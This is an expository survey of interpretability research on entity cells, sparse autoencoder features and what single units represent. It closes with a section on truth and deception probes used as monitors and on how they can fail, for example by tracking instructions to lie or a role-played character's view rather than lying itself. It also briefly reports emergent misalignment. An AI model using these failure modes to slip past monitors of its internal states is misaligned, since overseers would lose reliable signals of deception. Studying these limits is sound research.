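Yona and colleagues searched for single neurons that give a language model access to its stored information about one person, place or thing. They call them *entity cells*, by analogy with grandmother cells. Their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has 28 layers and more than half a million MLP neurons. They chose 200 well-known entities, including 48 people and 82 places.

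For each entity, they gave the model short prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they compared each activation *a* with the same neuron's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* on 399 general prompts:

*z* = (*a* − *μ*) / *σ*

(They add a tiny number, one millionth, to the denominators here and below to avoid dividing by zero.) They then ranked the neurons by a *stability score*:

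*S* = (mean of *z*)² / (standard deviation of *z*)

A neuron scores high if it responds strongly to the entity and about equally in every prompt. The highest-scoring neuron becomes the candidate entity cell. Each entity had only two prompts, so a few invented values can show how the score behaves.

| Neuron's response | *z* on each prompt | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
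| Strong and steady | 10 and 12 | 11 | 1 | 121 |
| Strong but erratic | 4 and 20 | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Weak, with nearly equal values | 1.000 and 1.001 | 1.0005 | 0.0005 | About 2,000 |

A weak neuron can therefore rank above a strong one if its two values happen to be almost the same, which is likely for some neurons among half a million. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity unstable.

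The score also doesn't compare a neuron's response to one entity with its response to others. The baseline comes from the last token of general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and that token need not be part of a name. A neuron that responded to every politician could therefore in principle get the top score for Obama. But the search gave almost every entity a different neuron, which is some evidence that the neurons are selective.

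For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. If the top neurons were coincidences spread evenly through the network, only about 21% would be there. But the score may favour early layers, because the activations at "Trump" there contain little information from the surrounding words and so vary less from prompt to prompt. Such a bias would also make the search likely to find neurons that depend on the name as written.

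### What happens when researchers suppress or activate the cells

Because a high score shows only a correlation, the team also suppressed each cell while the model answered questions. They multiplied its activation by numbers decreasing from 1 to −3. Multiplying by 0 switches the cell off, and multiplying by −3 reverses the sign of its activation and triples its size. This changes the activations temporarily and leaves the weights intact.

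They scored the model's recall so that 1 meant normal recall, and compared it with recall for names the model didn't know. At −3, the score for Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump, the control, fell from 1.0 to 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 cells passed the test, meaning that suppressing the cell substantially reduced recall of its entity without disrupting the model in general. The pass rate was lower for people (26 of 48), and the cells for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali all failed.

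Trump was a good choice of control because he is also a US president. If the Obama cell were the model's only means of recalling presidents, suppressing it should have lowered both scores. However, the result doesn't show whether the cell represents Obama or only his name, because a cell that recognised only the name would also be necessary for answering a question that used it.

The team also removed the name from the question and tried to restore the missing knowledge. For example, they asked "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at X to an average over many entities, and then activated the Obama cell at that position. They counted it as a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

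They asked two questions about each of the 131 entities whose cells had passed. The model succeeded on 109 of these 262 questions when the name was present, and the main comparison uses only those 109. Activating the right cell restored success on 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% for activating a different entity's cell and 1.8% for using the average activations alone. Activating more cells hardly helped. One cell was enough for 41 of the 79 entities in this part of the test, and several cells were enough for 42.

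A single cell can therefore give the model access to facts about an entity when the name is absent. This is stronger evidence than a list of inputs that make the cell fire. But for each entity, the researchers tried nine intervention strengths, from 1 to 200, and reported the one that worked best. They say this may make the results look too good. Choosing the strength with one set of questions and measuring success on another would be a stricter test.

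Success on this measure may have another explanation. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, recorded how a model's activations change when one entity replaces another in a question, then added this change to a different question about the same entity. For JDeveloper, a software tool from Oracle that uses the language Java, a faithful transfer should favour "Oracle" in a question about the developer and "Java" in a question about the language. In small models, the transfer mainly reproduced the part of the change that both questions share, such as a general shift from one answer towards the other. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, it removed 49% of the error in predicting the whole change, but its predictions of the question-specific part were 11% worse than assuming no change. Some larger models did better on that part.

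Activating the Obama cell might similarly make "Michelle" more likely whatever the question. The comparison with a wrong cell doesn't rule this out, because a cell for Paris wouldn't promote "Michelle" anyway. Researchers could check by activating the Obama cell while the model answers a question about where X was born. If the probability of "Michelle" rises as much as it does for the question about X's spouse, the cell promotes words associated with Obama, and the model may not be looking up the particular fact.

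The results are also much weaker in other models. In the table, an entity passes the activation test if the answer regains at least 30% of its normal probability and is more likely, by a set margin, than with no activation or with a wrong cell activated. The test allowed up to five neurons per entity.

| Model | Entities that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, entities that passed the activation test |
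|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

After Qwen2.5-7B was trained further to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top cell. In OLMo, however, suppressing a cell also reduced recall of the control entity. Finding entity cells in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model stores its knowledge the same way.

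### Whether the cells respond to entities or to words

Yona and colleagues think the cells provide access to an entity's identity rather than to one string of text. They found that most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same cell. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a cell, as did versions of "Paris" in several scripts. An acronym and a full name have few letters in common, so this rules out a simple detector of one spelling. But all these inputs are names, so a cell that responded to any familiar way of writing "Paris" would pass the test even if it didn't respond to "the capital of France".

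The cells shared by Troy and Helen of Troy, and by Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, raise a similar doubt. The table adds two more pairs from the paper's list and the results of the suppression test.

| Names | Top neuron | Passed the suppression test |
|---|---|---|
| Troy; Helen of Troy | Same | Troy only |
| Madrid; Atlético de Madrid | Same | Both |
| Japan; Empire of Japan | Same | Both |
| Mexico; New Mexico | Different | New Mexico only |

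The search reads each neuron at the last token of the name, so the shared neurons may be responding to "Troy", "Madrid" and "Japan" as words. The two names for Japan could instead share a neuron because the Empire of Japan was an earlier form of the same state, but that wouldn't explain why a city shares one with a football club or a woman.

Mexico and New Mexico are evidence against the idea that every cell depends only on the last word. The cell for New Mexico is in a later layer than the three shared cells, and the model may have had more opportunity to combine "New" with "Mexico" by that layer, but this is only a guess because there are so few pairs.

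Association could also explain why Troy and Helen share a cell, but the suppression test partly addresses this. Suppressing the cell damaged recall of Troy but affected recall of Helen too little to pass the test. Although the cell fires at the end of "Helen of Troy", the model doesn't seem to depend on it for facts about her. Harding's second criterion therefore gives little reason to say that the cell represents Helen.

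The Madrid cell is harder to interpret because the model seems to use it for both the city and the club. If researchers had used Atlético as the control when they suppressed the cell, the damage would probably not have looked specific to Madrid. The cell might represent the word "Madrid", and later layers might use the word "Atlético" to determine which Madrid the text is about.

New inputs could separate these explanations. Some writers call Helen of Troy "Helen of Sparta", and there is also a city called Troy in New York State. A cell for the word "Troy" should fire for the American city and not for "Helen of Sparta", while a cell for things connected with the Trojan War should do the opposite. Researchers could test the Madrid cell with the club's nickname, "Atleti".

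These experiments include no equivalent of Harding's correction test. To run one, researchers would need cases where the model confuses two entities and gives a wrong answer. They could then suppress the wrong entity's cell, activate the right entity's cell and see whether the answer improves. Without such cases, it is hard to say whether a cell's response to the "wrong" name is an error or part of what the cell represents.

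### An audit of 17 models

When a search through many neurons finds a good match partly by chance, the part due to chance doesn't carry over to new inputs. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) accounted for this when they audited 17 language models from five developers, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They measured a neuron's selectivity with *d*′ ("d-prime"), which is usually defined as

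*d*′ = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) / standard deviation

In one representative model, the most selective neurons had a *d*′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on new sentences, a fall of about two thirds. If activations follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is halfway between the two means, a *d*′ of 6 corresponds to an error rate of 0.13%. A *d*′ of 2 corresponds to 16%. For several concepts, the neuron did worse on new sentences than neurons chosen for meaningless "pseudo-concepts". (The 2005 study of patients' brains reduced this problem by choosing people in one session and testing the units again in a later one.)

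The most selective neurons also failed to steer the model toward the concept. When Wu and colleagues held one at a high activation, the model's output only got worse. Adding a direction that involved many neurons worked. With a direction for Paris, an everyday story about a woman drinking coffee gained a Parisian street and a view of the Eiffel Tower. When they made the addition too strong, the model kept repeating "Parisian".

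Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with the success of the entity cells. Yona and colleagues chose neurons for their stability at the end of a name and activated them in a question that already had a place for an entity. Wu and colleagues chose neurons for their selectivity and tested whether they would make the model bring up a concept. A cell might help the model look up a person when a question calls for one, yet be unable to change the subject of a story. Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, where Yona and colleagues found the cells less effective than in Qwen2.5-7B.

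Yona and colleagues also tested suppression and activation on different questions from the prompts they had used to select the cells, so luck in the selection can't easily explain the 63.3%. The audit is a better reason to doubt claims that rest only on a neuron's selectivity, or on an intervention whose strength the researchers chose after seeing the results. Wu and colleagues chose the layer and strength for their steering experiments using some concepts, then measured the effect on others. Between 71% and 100% of concepts passed in Qwen3 models of five sizes.

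Even these steering results don't show exactly what a direction represents. To measure the effect of the Paris direction, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French" with that of words for Tokyo. A direction for France in general or for the word "Paris" could also pass this test. Wu and colleagues built their directions from both sentences that named the concept and sentences that only described it. They recommend further tests that leave the name out, which would show whether descriptions alone can produce a direction for the city.

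### Tests that separate the person from the correlates

Most of the evidence so far compares an entity with unrelated ones, so it fits many hypotheses about what the unit represents. A better experiment starts with a list of rival hypotheses and uses inputs for which they predict different results. The table does this for a possible Obama unit in a model that accepts text and pictures.

Each input should leave out the other correlates. The alias "the 44th president" would mention Obama's office, so the table identifies him by one of his books instead. The table also uses his wife's birth name, Michelle Robinson, to avoid the word "Obama". An alias, a namesake, a look-alike and an associate still can't show whether a unit represents Obama or US presidents in general, so the last column adds another president.

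| What the unit represents | Alias: "the author of *Dreams from My Father*" | Namesake: Obama, a city in Japan | Look-alike: a photograph of an impersonator | Associate: the childhood of Michelle Robinson | Same category: a biography of Lincoln |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Obama" | Silent | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Barack Obama | Fires | Silent | Fires if the model is fooled, less once a caption corrects it | Silent or weak | Silent |
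| Anyone who looks like him | Silent | Silent | Fires, whatever the caption | Silent | Silent |
| US presidents | Fires | Silent | Fires if the model is fooled, less once a caption corrects it | Silent | Fires |
| Michelle Obama | Silent or weak | Silent | Silent or weak | Fires | Silent |

These predictions assume that the model recognises the alias and can tell the city from the man. If it can't, a unit that represents Obama may not fire on the alias, or may fire on the city. Researchers should therefore ask the model who or what each text is about before they interpret the unit's response.

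A unit that represents one person can also fire weakly for someone associated with them, so researchers should suppress the unit on each input as well as record its activation. If the unit represents Barack Obama and fires on text about Michelle Robinson only by association, suppressing it should damage answers about him and leave answers about her childhood intact. If it represents her, suppressing it should damage the answers about her childhood and not those about him.

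## Whether a feature found by a decomposition is the right unit

The tests for a possible Obama unit assume that researchers have found the right part of the network to test. A single neuron may be the wrong part, and so may a sparse autoencoder feature.

### From neurons to features

Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by overlapping them, may explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a tiny network trained to compress five numbers into two and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important numbers when all five were usually nonzero, but stored more than two when most were usually zero.

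A network can fit five properties, A to E, into two dimensions by pointing their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. If only A is present, with strength 1, the reading along A's direction is 1. The readings along its two neighbours are cos 72° = 0.31, although neither is present, and the other two are cos 144° = −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and treats negative results as zero, only A's reading remains.

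This fails when A and C are present together. The readings along A and C are each 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the reading along B, which lies between them, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the subtraction, the network detects B, which is absent, and misses A and C. But if each property is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, A and C occur together only once in 10,000 inputs, so the extra storage may be worth an occasional error.

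Both neurons in this network respond to several of the five properties. But a neuron can also respond to several properties without superposition. For example, a network could store just two properties in two neurons along diagonal directions, so that each neuron responds to both. With or without superposition, the direction for a property may not match any single neuron, so researchers train sparse autoencoders to look for directions instead.

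### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature found in this way is Rhee's example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest autoencoder, which contained the bridge feature, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

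Nearly all the feature's strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It was also the most active feature, on average, for the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages such as Japanese, Russian and Greek. The feature therefore doesn't respond only to the English name, but it could still be responding to the bridge's name in other languages, since those sentences contain it. Its response to pictures of the bridge is better evidence that it represents the bridge itself, especially since the researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder only on text.

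*Scaling Monosemanticity* measured the specificity of its Golden Gate Bridge feature by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the bridge was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identified the bridge). The strong activations all fitted the label well. Weaker ones also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Both claims can be true if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones.

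Templeton and colleagues are less concerned about weak activations, because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good reason to ignore weak activations when predicting behaviour, but a weaker one when deciding what the feature represents, since a feature for San Francisco landmarks might also respond most strongly to the most famous landmark.

The steering result is evidence that the feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge itself. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, not as San Francisco or a landmark in general. But the feature never reaches that level without intervention, so the result is only indirect evidence about its normal role.

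The researchers tested competing interpretations more directly for another feature, which fired on a misspelled variable in computer code. It fired on the same mistake in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it was not a feature for typos in general. It also fired on division by zero, so they rejected "typos in code" as too narrow and settled on "errors in code".

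Similar tests could narrow down what the bridge feature represents. Researchers could test it on a description of the bridge that leaves out its name and on a nineteenth-century account of the Golden Gate, the strait the bridge now crosses. The description would also test the feature's sensitivity, which Templeton and colleagues largely did not measure because it is hard to produce an unbiased set of texts about a concept.

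### General features with gaps

Sensitivity matters because a feature can fit its label whenever it fires and still fail to fire in other cases where the label applies. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a feature in a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B that fired on most words beginning with S. It did not fire on "short", although the model could identify the word's first letter. A feature for the word "short" fired instead.

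The penalty on large activations explains the gap. Suppose the network stores "starts with S" and "short" as two directions at right angles, each with length 1. The word "short" has both properties, so its activations are the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, or about 1.41. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct this sum in two ways:

- with one feature for each property, which requires a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2, or
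- with a single feature that points diagonally between them, which requires only 1.41.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller penalty. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes "starts with S", and an "S" feature that does not activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. They reproduced it with four artificial properties. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

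In Gemma, they confirmed that the "short" feature had taken over representing that the word starts with S. Suppressing it affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than suppressing any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, suppressing it no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that others had published, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure relies on thresholds they chose by inspecting examples, and they think it underestimates the problem.

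Absorption could easily affect features for people. Every text about Obama concerns a US president, so a dictionary with an Obama feature might also have a presidents feature that does not activate when he is mentioned. A researcher would then find a unit for "US presidents except Obama", although the network itself may not have that category.

### Splitting a person into parts

The size of the dictionary also affects which features appear in it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, while a dictionary with nine can have one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations because a blue square then activates one feature instead of two. So a dictionary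 may contain a "blue square" feature even if the network represents only "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary. It had 2,304 items and rebuilt each direction from about four of them on average. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from items for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E.

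This might suggest that the feature represents a description rather than Einstein himself. Paul Ehrlich, a German Nobel laureate in medicine, was also a famous scientist whose name starts with E. If the Einstein feature were only the sum of its parts, it might respond to Ehrlich too. But the second dictionary accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the rest may include something specific to Einstein.

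A direction can represent one particular entity even if it shares parts with other directions. The name "Einstein" picks out one man, although its letters occur in many other names. The items that Leask and colleagues found are parts of the direction itself rather than of what it represents, and whether the feature represents Einstein depends on how the network uses the whole direction.

In a test of the labels, a language model read the descriptions of a feature's parts and chose which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong options were random features, so the model rarely had to tell Einstein from a similar physicist.

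A smaller dictionary does not solve the problem, because it leaves out features that a larger one finds. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in a dictionary had no close counterpart in another half its size. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that works best for the task. This is sensible engineering advice, but what a network represents should not depend on the size of the dictionary used to study it.

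### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often judge features by how well a short description predicts when they fire. A language model generates the description from examples. Researchers then give a model passages with certain words marked, and the model uses the description to predict whether those words activated the feature.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and sampled 100 features from each. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, though the gap was larger in the smallest models. Scores were near chance in a control where the same word produced a new random input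 each time it appeared.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still process the same word consistently. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature for the word "Obama" even though the network has learned nothing. That feature would carry information about the man, because his name tends to appear in texts about him. But it would represent him only in the thin sense, because training has not given it a function.

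Training did make a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. A feature that fires on a single word has a spread of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight words has a spread of 3 bits. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers. In random networks it tended to be lower, because their features fired on one or a few words. The researchers therefore don't conclude that features from trained networks are meaningless, but they recommend routinely comparing them with features from random networks.

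### Words that go along with reasoning

Even in a trained network, a sparse autoencoder feature may respond to a word rather than to what the word accompanies. For example, researchers have looked for "reasoning" features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text. But step-by-step solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore", so the features found this way may respond to those words rather than to reasoning.

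Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, show mathematically why the words may win. Suppose a dictionary's directions are at right angles, and the activations have strength *x* along one of them. If the penalty is *λ* times the size of each *z*, the sparse autoencoder does best by setting

*z* = max(*x* − *λ*/2, 0)

for positive *x*. Anything weaker than *λ*/2 disappears. Suppose that "wait" contributes 1 along a single direction, while the reasoning itself contributes 0.1 along each of 100 others. The two contributions are equally large overall, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. With *λ* = 0.4, the feature for "wait" keeps a value of 0.8, and all 100 of the others fall to zero.

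They then tested 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, taking the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each. When they inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning, between 45% and 90% of the features activated. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the features, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept the meaning but didn't activate them. No feature passed every test.

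The false alarms alone don't prove that these features represent words. A reasoning feature might fire by mistake when someone puts "therefore" in a recipe, just as the actress unit might fire for her impersonator. The paraphrases make this explanation less likely, because a feature that detects particular words should fire on the recipe and miss the paraphrase. The 45% to 90% range may be somewhat too high, since the researchers tried several ways of inserting words and classified each feature by whichever had the strongest effect.

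A person's name is also a stable cue, while what people write about that person varies widely. By the same mechanism, a sparse autoencoder may be more likely to find a feature for the name than for the person, although Ma and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether the same features come back

If a feature reflects something in the network, it should reappear when researchers repeat the decomposition. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and the same data, changing only the random starting point. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Many features reappeared nearly every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few fell in between.

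Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial things. Automatically written descriptions mentioned a "substring" (a fragment of text) for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in each run, so they were not just noise. Two surveyors can describe the same field, one using lines that run north and east and the other using lines that run north-east and south-east, and neither pair of lines is more real. If the network represents a few related people in such a region, the question of which feature is "the Obama feature" may have no good answer, even though the region as a whole carries information about all of them.

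How stable features look also depends on the network and the method. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve physics equations and found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features, where 1 means identical directions. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a change to sparse autoencoder training makes separately trained dictionaries considerably more alike.

Stability does not prove that a feature is the right unit. Gerasimov and colleagues counted two features as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees between them. This threshold is far stricter than chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it may be too loose to tell a feature for Obama from one for recent presidents. Absorption could also recur in every run, because it lowers the sparsity penalty.

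### Two contents, a mistake or a badly drawn unit

Suppose a feature labelled "the actress" also fires on some pictures of her impersonator. It might represent both people, represent only the actress and sometimes fire in error, or be a direction that doesn't match anything the network uses. The activations may look the same in all three cases, so researchers need other tests to distinguish them.

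| Test | Two contents | One content, sometimes mistaken | Badly drawn unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| See whom the network names in those pictures | The impersonator, if other units separate the women | The actress | The impersonator |
| Add a caption that identifies the impersonator | The unit keeps firing | The unit fires less | No clear prediction |
| Suppress the unit | Answers about both women get worse | The wrong answers improve | Little effect, or effects on unrelated answers |
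| Train new dictionaries of different sizes | The same mixture returns | The same errors return | The pattern often changes |

These results are typical, but a single test can mislead. An early layer may represent the impersonator as the actress and a later layer may correct the error, so the network can answer correctly even when the early unit is wrong. The "S" feature shows how to combine the tests. If its failure to activate on "short" had been an error in the network, Gemma should have had trouble identifying the word's first letter. Gemma had no trouble, and suppressing the "short" feature showed that this feature carried the first-letter information, so the error was in how the dictionary divided up the activations.

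The bridge feature's weak activations are harder to diagnose. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers five possible explanations, which differ on these distinctions. The model may be less confident that the bridge is present, in which case the feature would still represent only the bridge. The feature may represent related ideas as well as the bridge. The sparse autoencoder may have separated the features badly. Overlapping directions may interfere with one another inside the model, as in the pentagon example, and cause errors in the model itself. Or the researchers' label may be slightly wrong.

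A wrong label can make a unit with one content look as if it had several. Suppose a unit responds when a gas warms up and also when two gases mix. Someone who had never heard of entropy, which rises in both cases, would probably call the two events unrelated. A unit that responds to an odd collection of people may likewise track something they share that the researcher hasn't noticed.

### Whether every concept has its own unit

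Some hopes for AI safety depend on listing all of a model's features and checking whether any are dangerous. Even if researchers find many good features, this can work only if the *strong feature hypothesis* is true. According to this hypothesis, a network represents everything as directions, each with a single meaning that people can understand, so a complete list of them would describe the whole computation.

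A feature found by a decomposition may not be the right unit, for several reasons. There is no fixed list of simple concepts. "Dog" seems simple, but so does "greyhound", and it is unclear whether a network should have a unit for one, the other or both. Some units may also track the network's own calculations, such as how many steps it has completed, and a list of the inputs that activate them would reveal little. A unit's role might also change with the task, so that no single label would be right in every context.

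A network's outputs may also reflect something that no unit in it represents. A chess program may rank one move above another because a search through thousands of continuations scored it higher. The program stores the ranking, but perhaps nothing in it represents the reason. In the same way, a language model might answer questions about Obama using many separate predictive patterns, with no "Obama" unit connecting them.

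Defenders of feature research can accept all of this, because experiments with probes and steering still provide good evidence that networks store many things as directions. A claim about one unit doesn't need the strong hypothesis. The bridge feature could represent the bridge even if most of the model couldn't be described in this way. But researchers can't assume that a model has an Obama unit just because it contains a lot of information about Obama, and failing to find a unit for deception would not show that a model can't deceive.

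Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, doubts that single units represent human concepts. For a unit to represent a concept, he requires that it be active when the concept applies, and that removing it take away or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. He argues that well-known evidence from image networks doesn't convincingly meet either requirement. Network dissection, a 2017 method, compared the part of an image that activated a unit with the part that showed a concept. It divided the area they shared by the total area they covered and accepted any score above 4%. If each part covered 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels would be enough, since 8/192 is 4.2%. Even the best examples scored only about 30%.

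In a follow-up study, removing such units also had little effect, reducing accuracy on the relevant class of images by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. One network had up to 37 units that matched "airplane", and Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 would have only a minor effect.

That expectation needs a separate test, because removing one of 37 contributing units would be expected to have only a small effect. His definition also allows several units together to form a representation, so his evidence is stronger against the claim that single units represent concepts than against the claim that networks do. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B come closer to meeting his challenge, although the evidence for such cells was much weaker in other models.

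Freiesleben also cites experiments in which discouraging units from specialising in one class sometimes improved a network's accuracy, so good performance is no evidence that a network has specialised units.

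## What this means for monitors that read a model's internal states

A monitor's designers don't need to find a separate unit for every concept, because they can train a probe on thousands of neurons at once and have the monitor raise an alarm when the probe's score is high. But anyone who calls the result a "lie detector" is still claiming that the score tracks lying itself, when it may track something that usually accompanies lying.

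Suppose a probe meant to detect lies responds only to instructions to lie. Its accuracy is then the share of cases in which a lie and an instruction to lie are either both present or both absent.

| Where researchers use the probe | Cases in which lies and instructions coincide | Right answers in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 95% | 950 |
| A setting where they coincide half the time | 50% | 500 |
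| A setting where they never coincide | 0% | 0 |

A probe that responds to lies themselves, but errs at random in 5% of cases, also scores 95% in validation. More cases of the same kind won't separate the two probes. The probes differ on the 50 validation cases that have a lie or an instruction but not both, where the instruction probe gets all 50 wrong and the lie probe gets only two or three wrong. If the validation set has no such cases, as when the coin never moved in CoinRun, its scores can't show which property a probe follows.

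### Probes for truth

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, and it did well on simple facts. Their data contained statements such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negations in earlier work, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

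A probe could produce this pattern by responding to whether a subject and a description usually go together. It would be right about "Paris is the capital of France" and wrong about "Paris is not the capital of France". On a test with equal numbers of plain and negated sentences, it would score 50%.

Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without using labels at all. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores. If the scores are *p*₊ and *p*₋, training minimises

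(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The left-hand term is large when the two scores don't add up to 1, and the right-hand term prevents the probe from giving both a score of 0.5. A probe for truth gives 1 and 0, so its total penalty is zero. But if a character in the text has a firm and consistent opinion on every statement, a probe for that character's opinion also has a penalty of zero. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method can produce a probe for a character's opinion instead of the truth.

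Herrmann and Levinstein list other properties that are hard to separate from truth, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. They propose four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before researchers call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions whose answers the model ought to know.
- *Coherence*: it stays the same when someone rephrases a statement, reverses when someone negates it, and works for combinations such as "A and B".
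- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way for cities, numbers and any other subject.
- *Use*: the model relies on it to choose its output. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, for example, the model should give worse advice about rain.

The 2023 probe met the accuracy criterion but failed on negations, and Contrast-Consistent Search met the coherence criterion but still picked up a character's opinion. Requiring all four criteria is much stricter. Even so, a representation of "what the current character believes" could meet all four if the character is well informed, because the model would use that character's beliefs to write the character's lines. A chatbot's usual persona, a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, is such a character, and its beliefs match the truth on most questions that researchers ask.

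### Truth or the current character's view

Researchers can separate the two by having the model play someone who is wrong. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more "factual" than true ones.

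The direction may have tracked which answer the situation called for. To rule this out, the researchers trained a new probe that included opposite-day examples, so that its direction stayed the same whichever answer was expected. They tested it on a scripted conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The direction still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the conversation's topics. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction shifted back and forth depending on which side was being argued.

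A monitor based on this direction would have labelled false claims about chakras as true. The swings during the argument make it unlikely that the direction represents truth and the model's beliefs changed. Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction changed the direction much less.

Reading a different layer doesn't solve this problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that early layers seem to capture surface features, which is a reason to read later ones. But in Gemma, the reversals appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as researchers could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers.

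Role-play doesn't always have this effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. They then scored false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". On their scale, 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Training the model to speak as the figure raised the scores of these claims by only 0.05, although the model took on the figure's identity in 98% of its answers.

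Training that causes "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, had a larger effect. It raised false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

The two studies may differ because of the conversations they used. The chakra conversation argued for the claims that the researchers then tested, whereas the Darwin prompt described who Darwin was. Either way, a probe's accuracy on plain facts would not have predicted which kind of role-play would reverse it.

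### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the best-known deception probe of 2025. They paired simple factual statements with an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and trained a linear probe to tell the two cases apart. They reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones.

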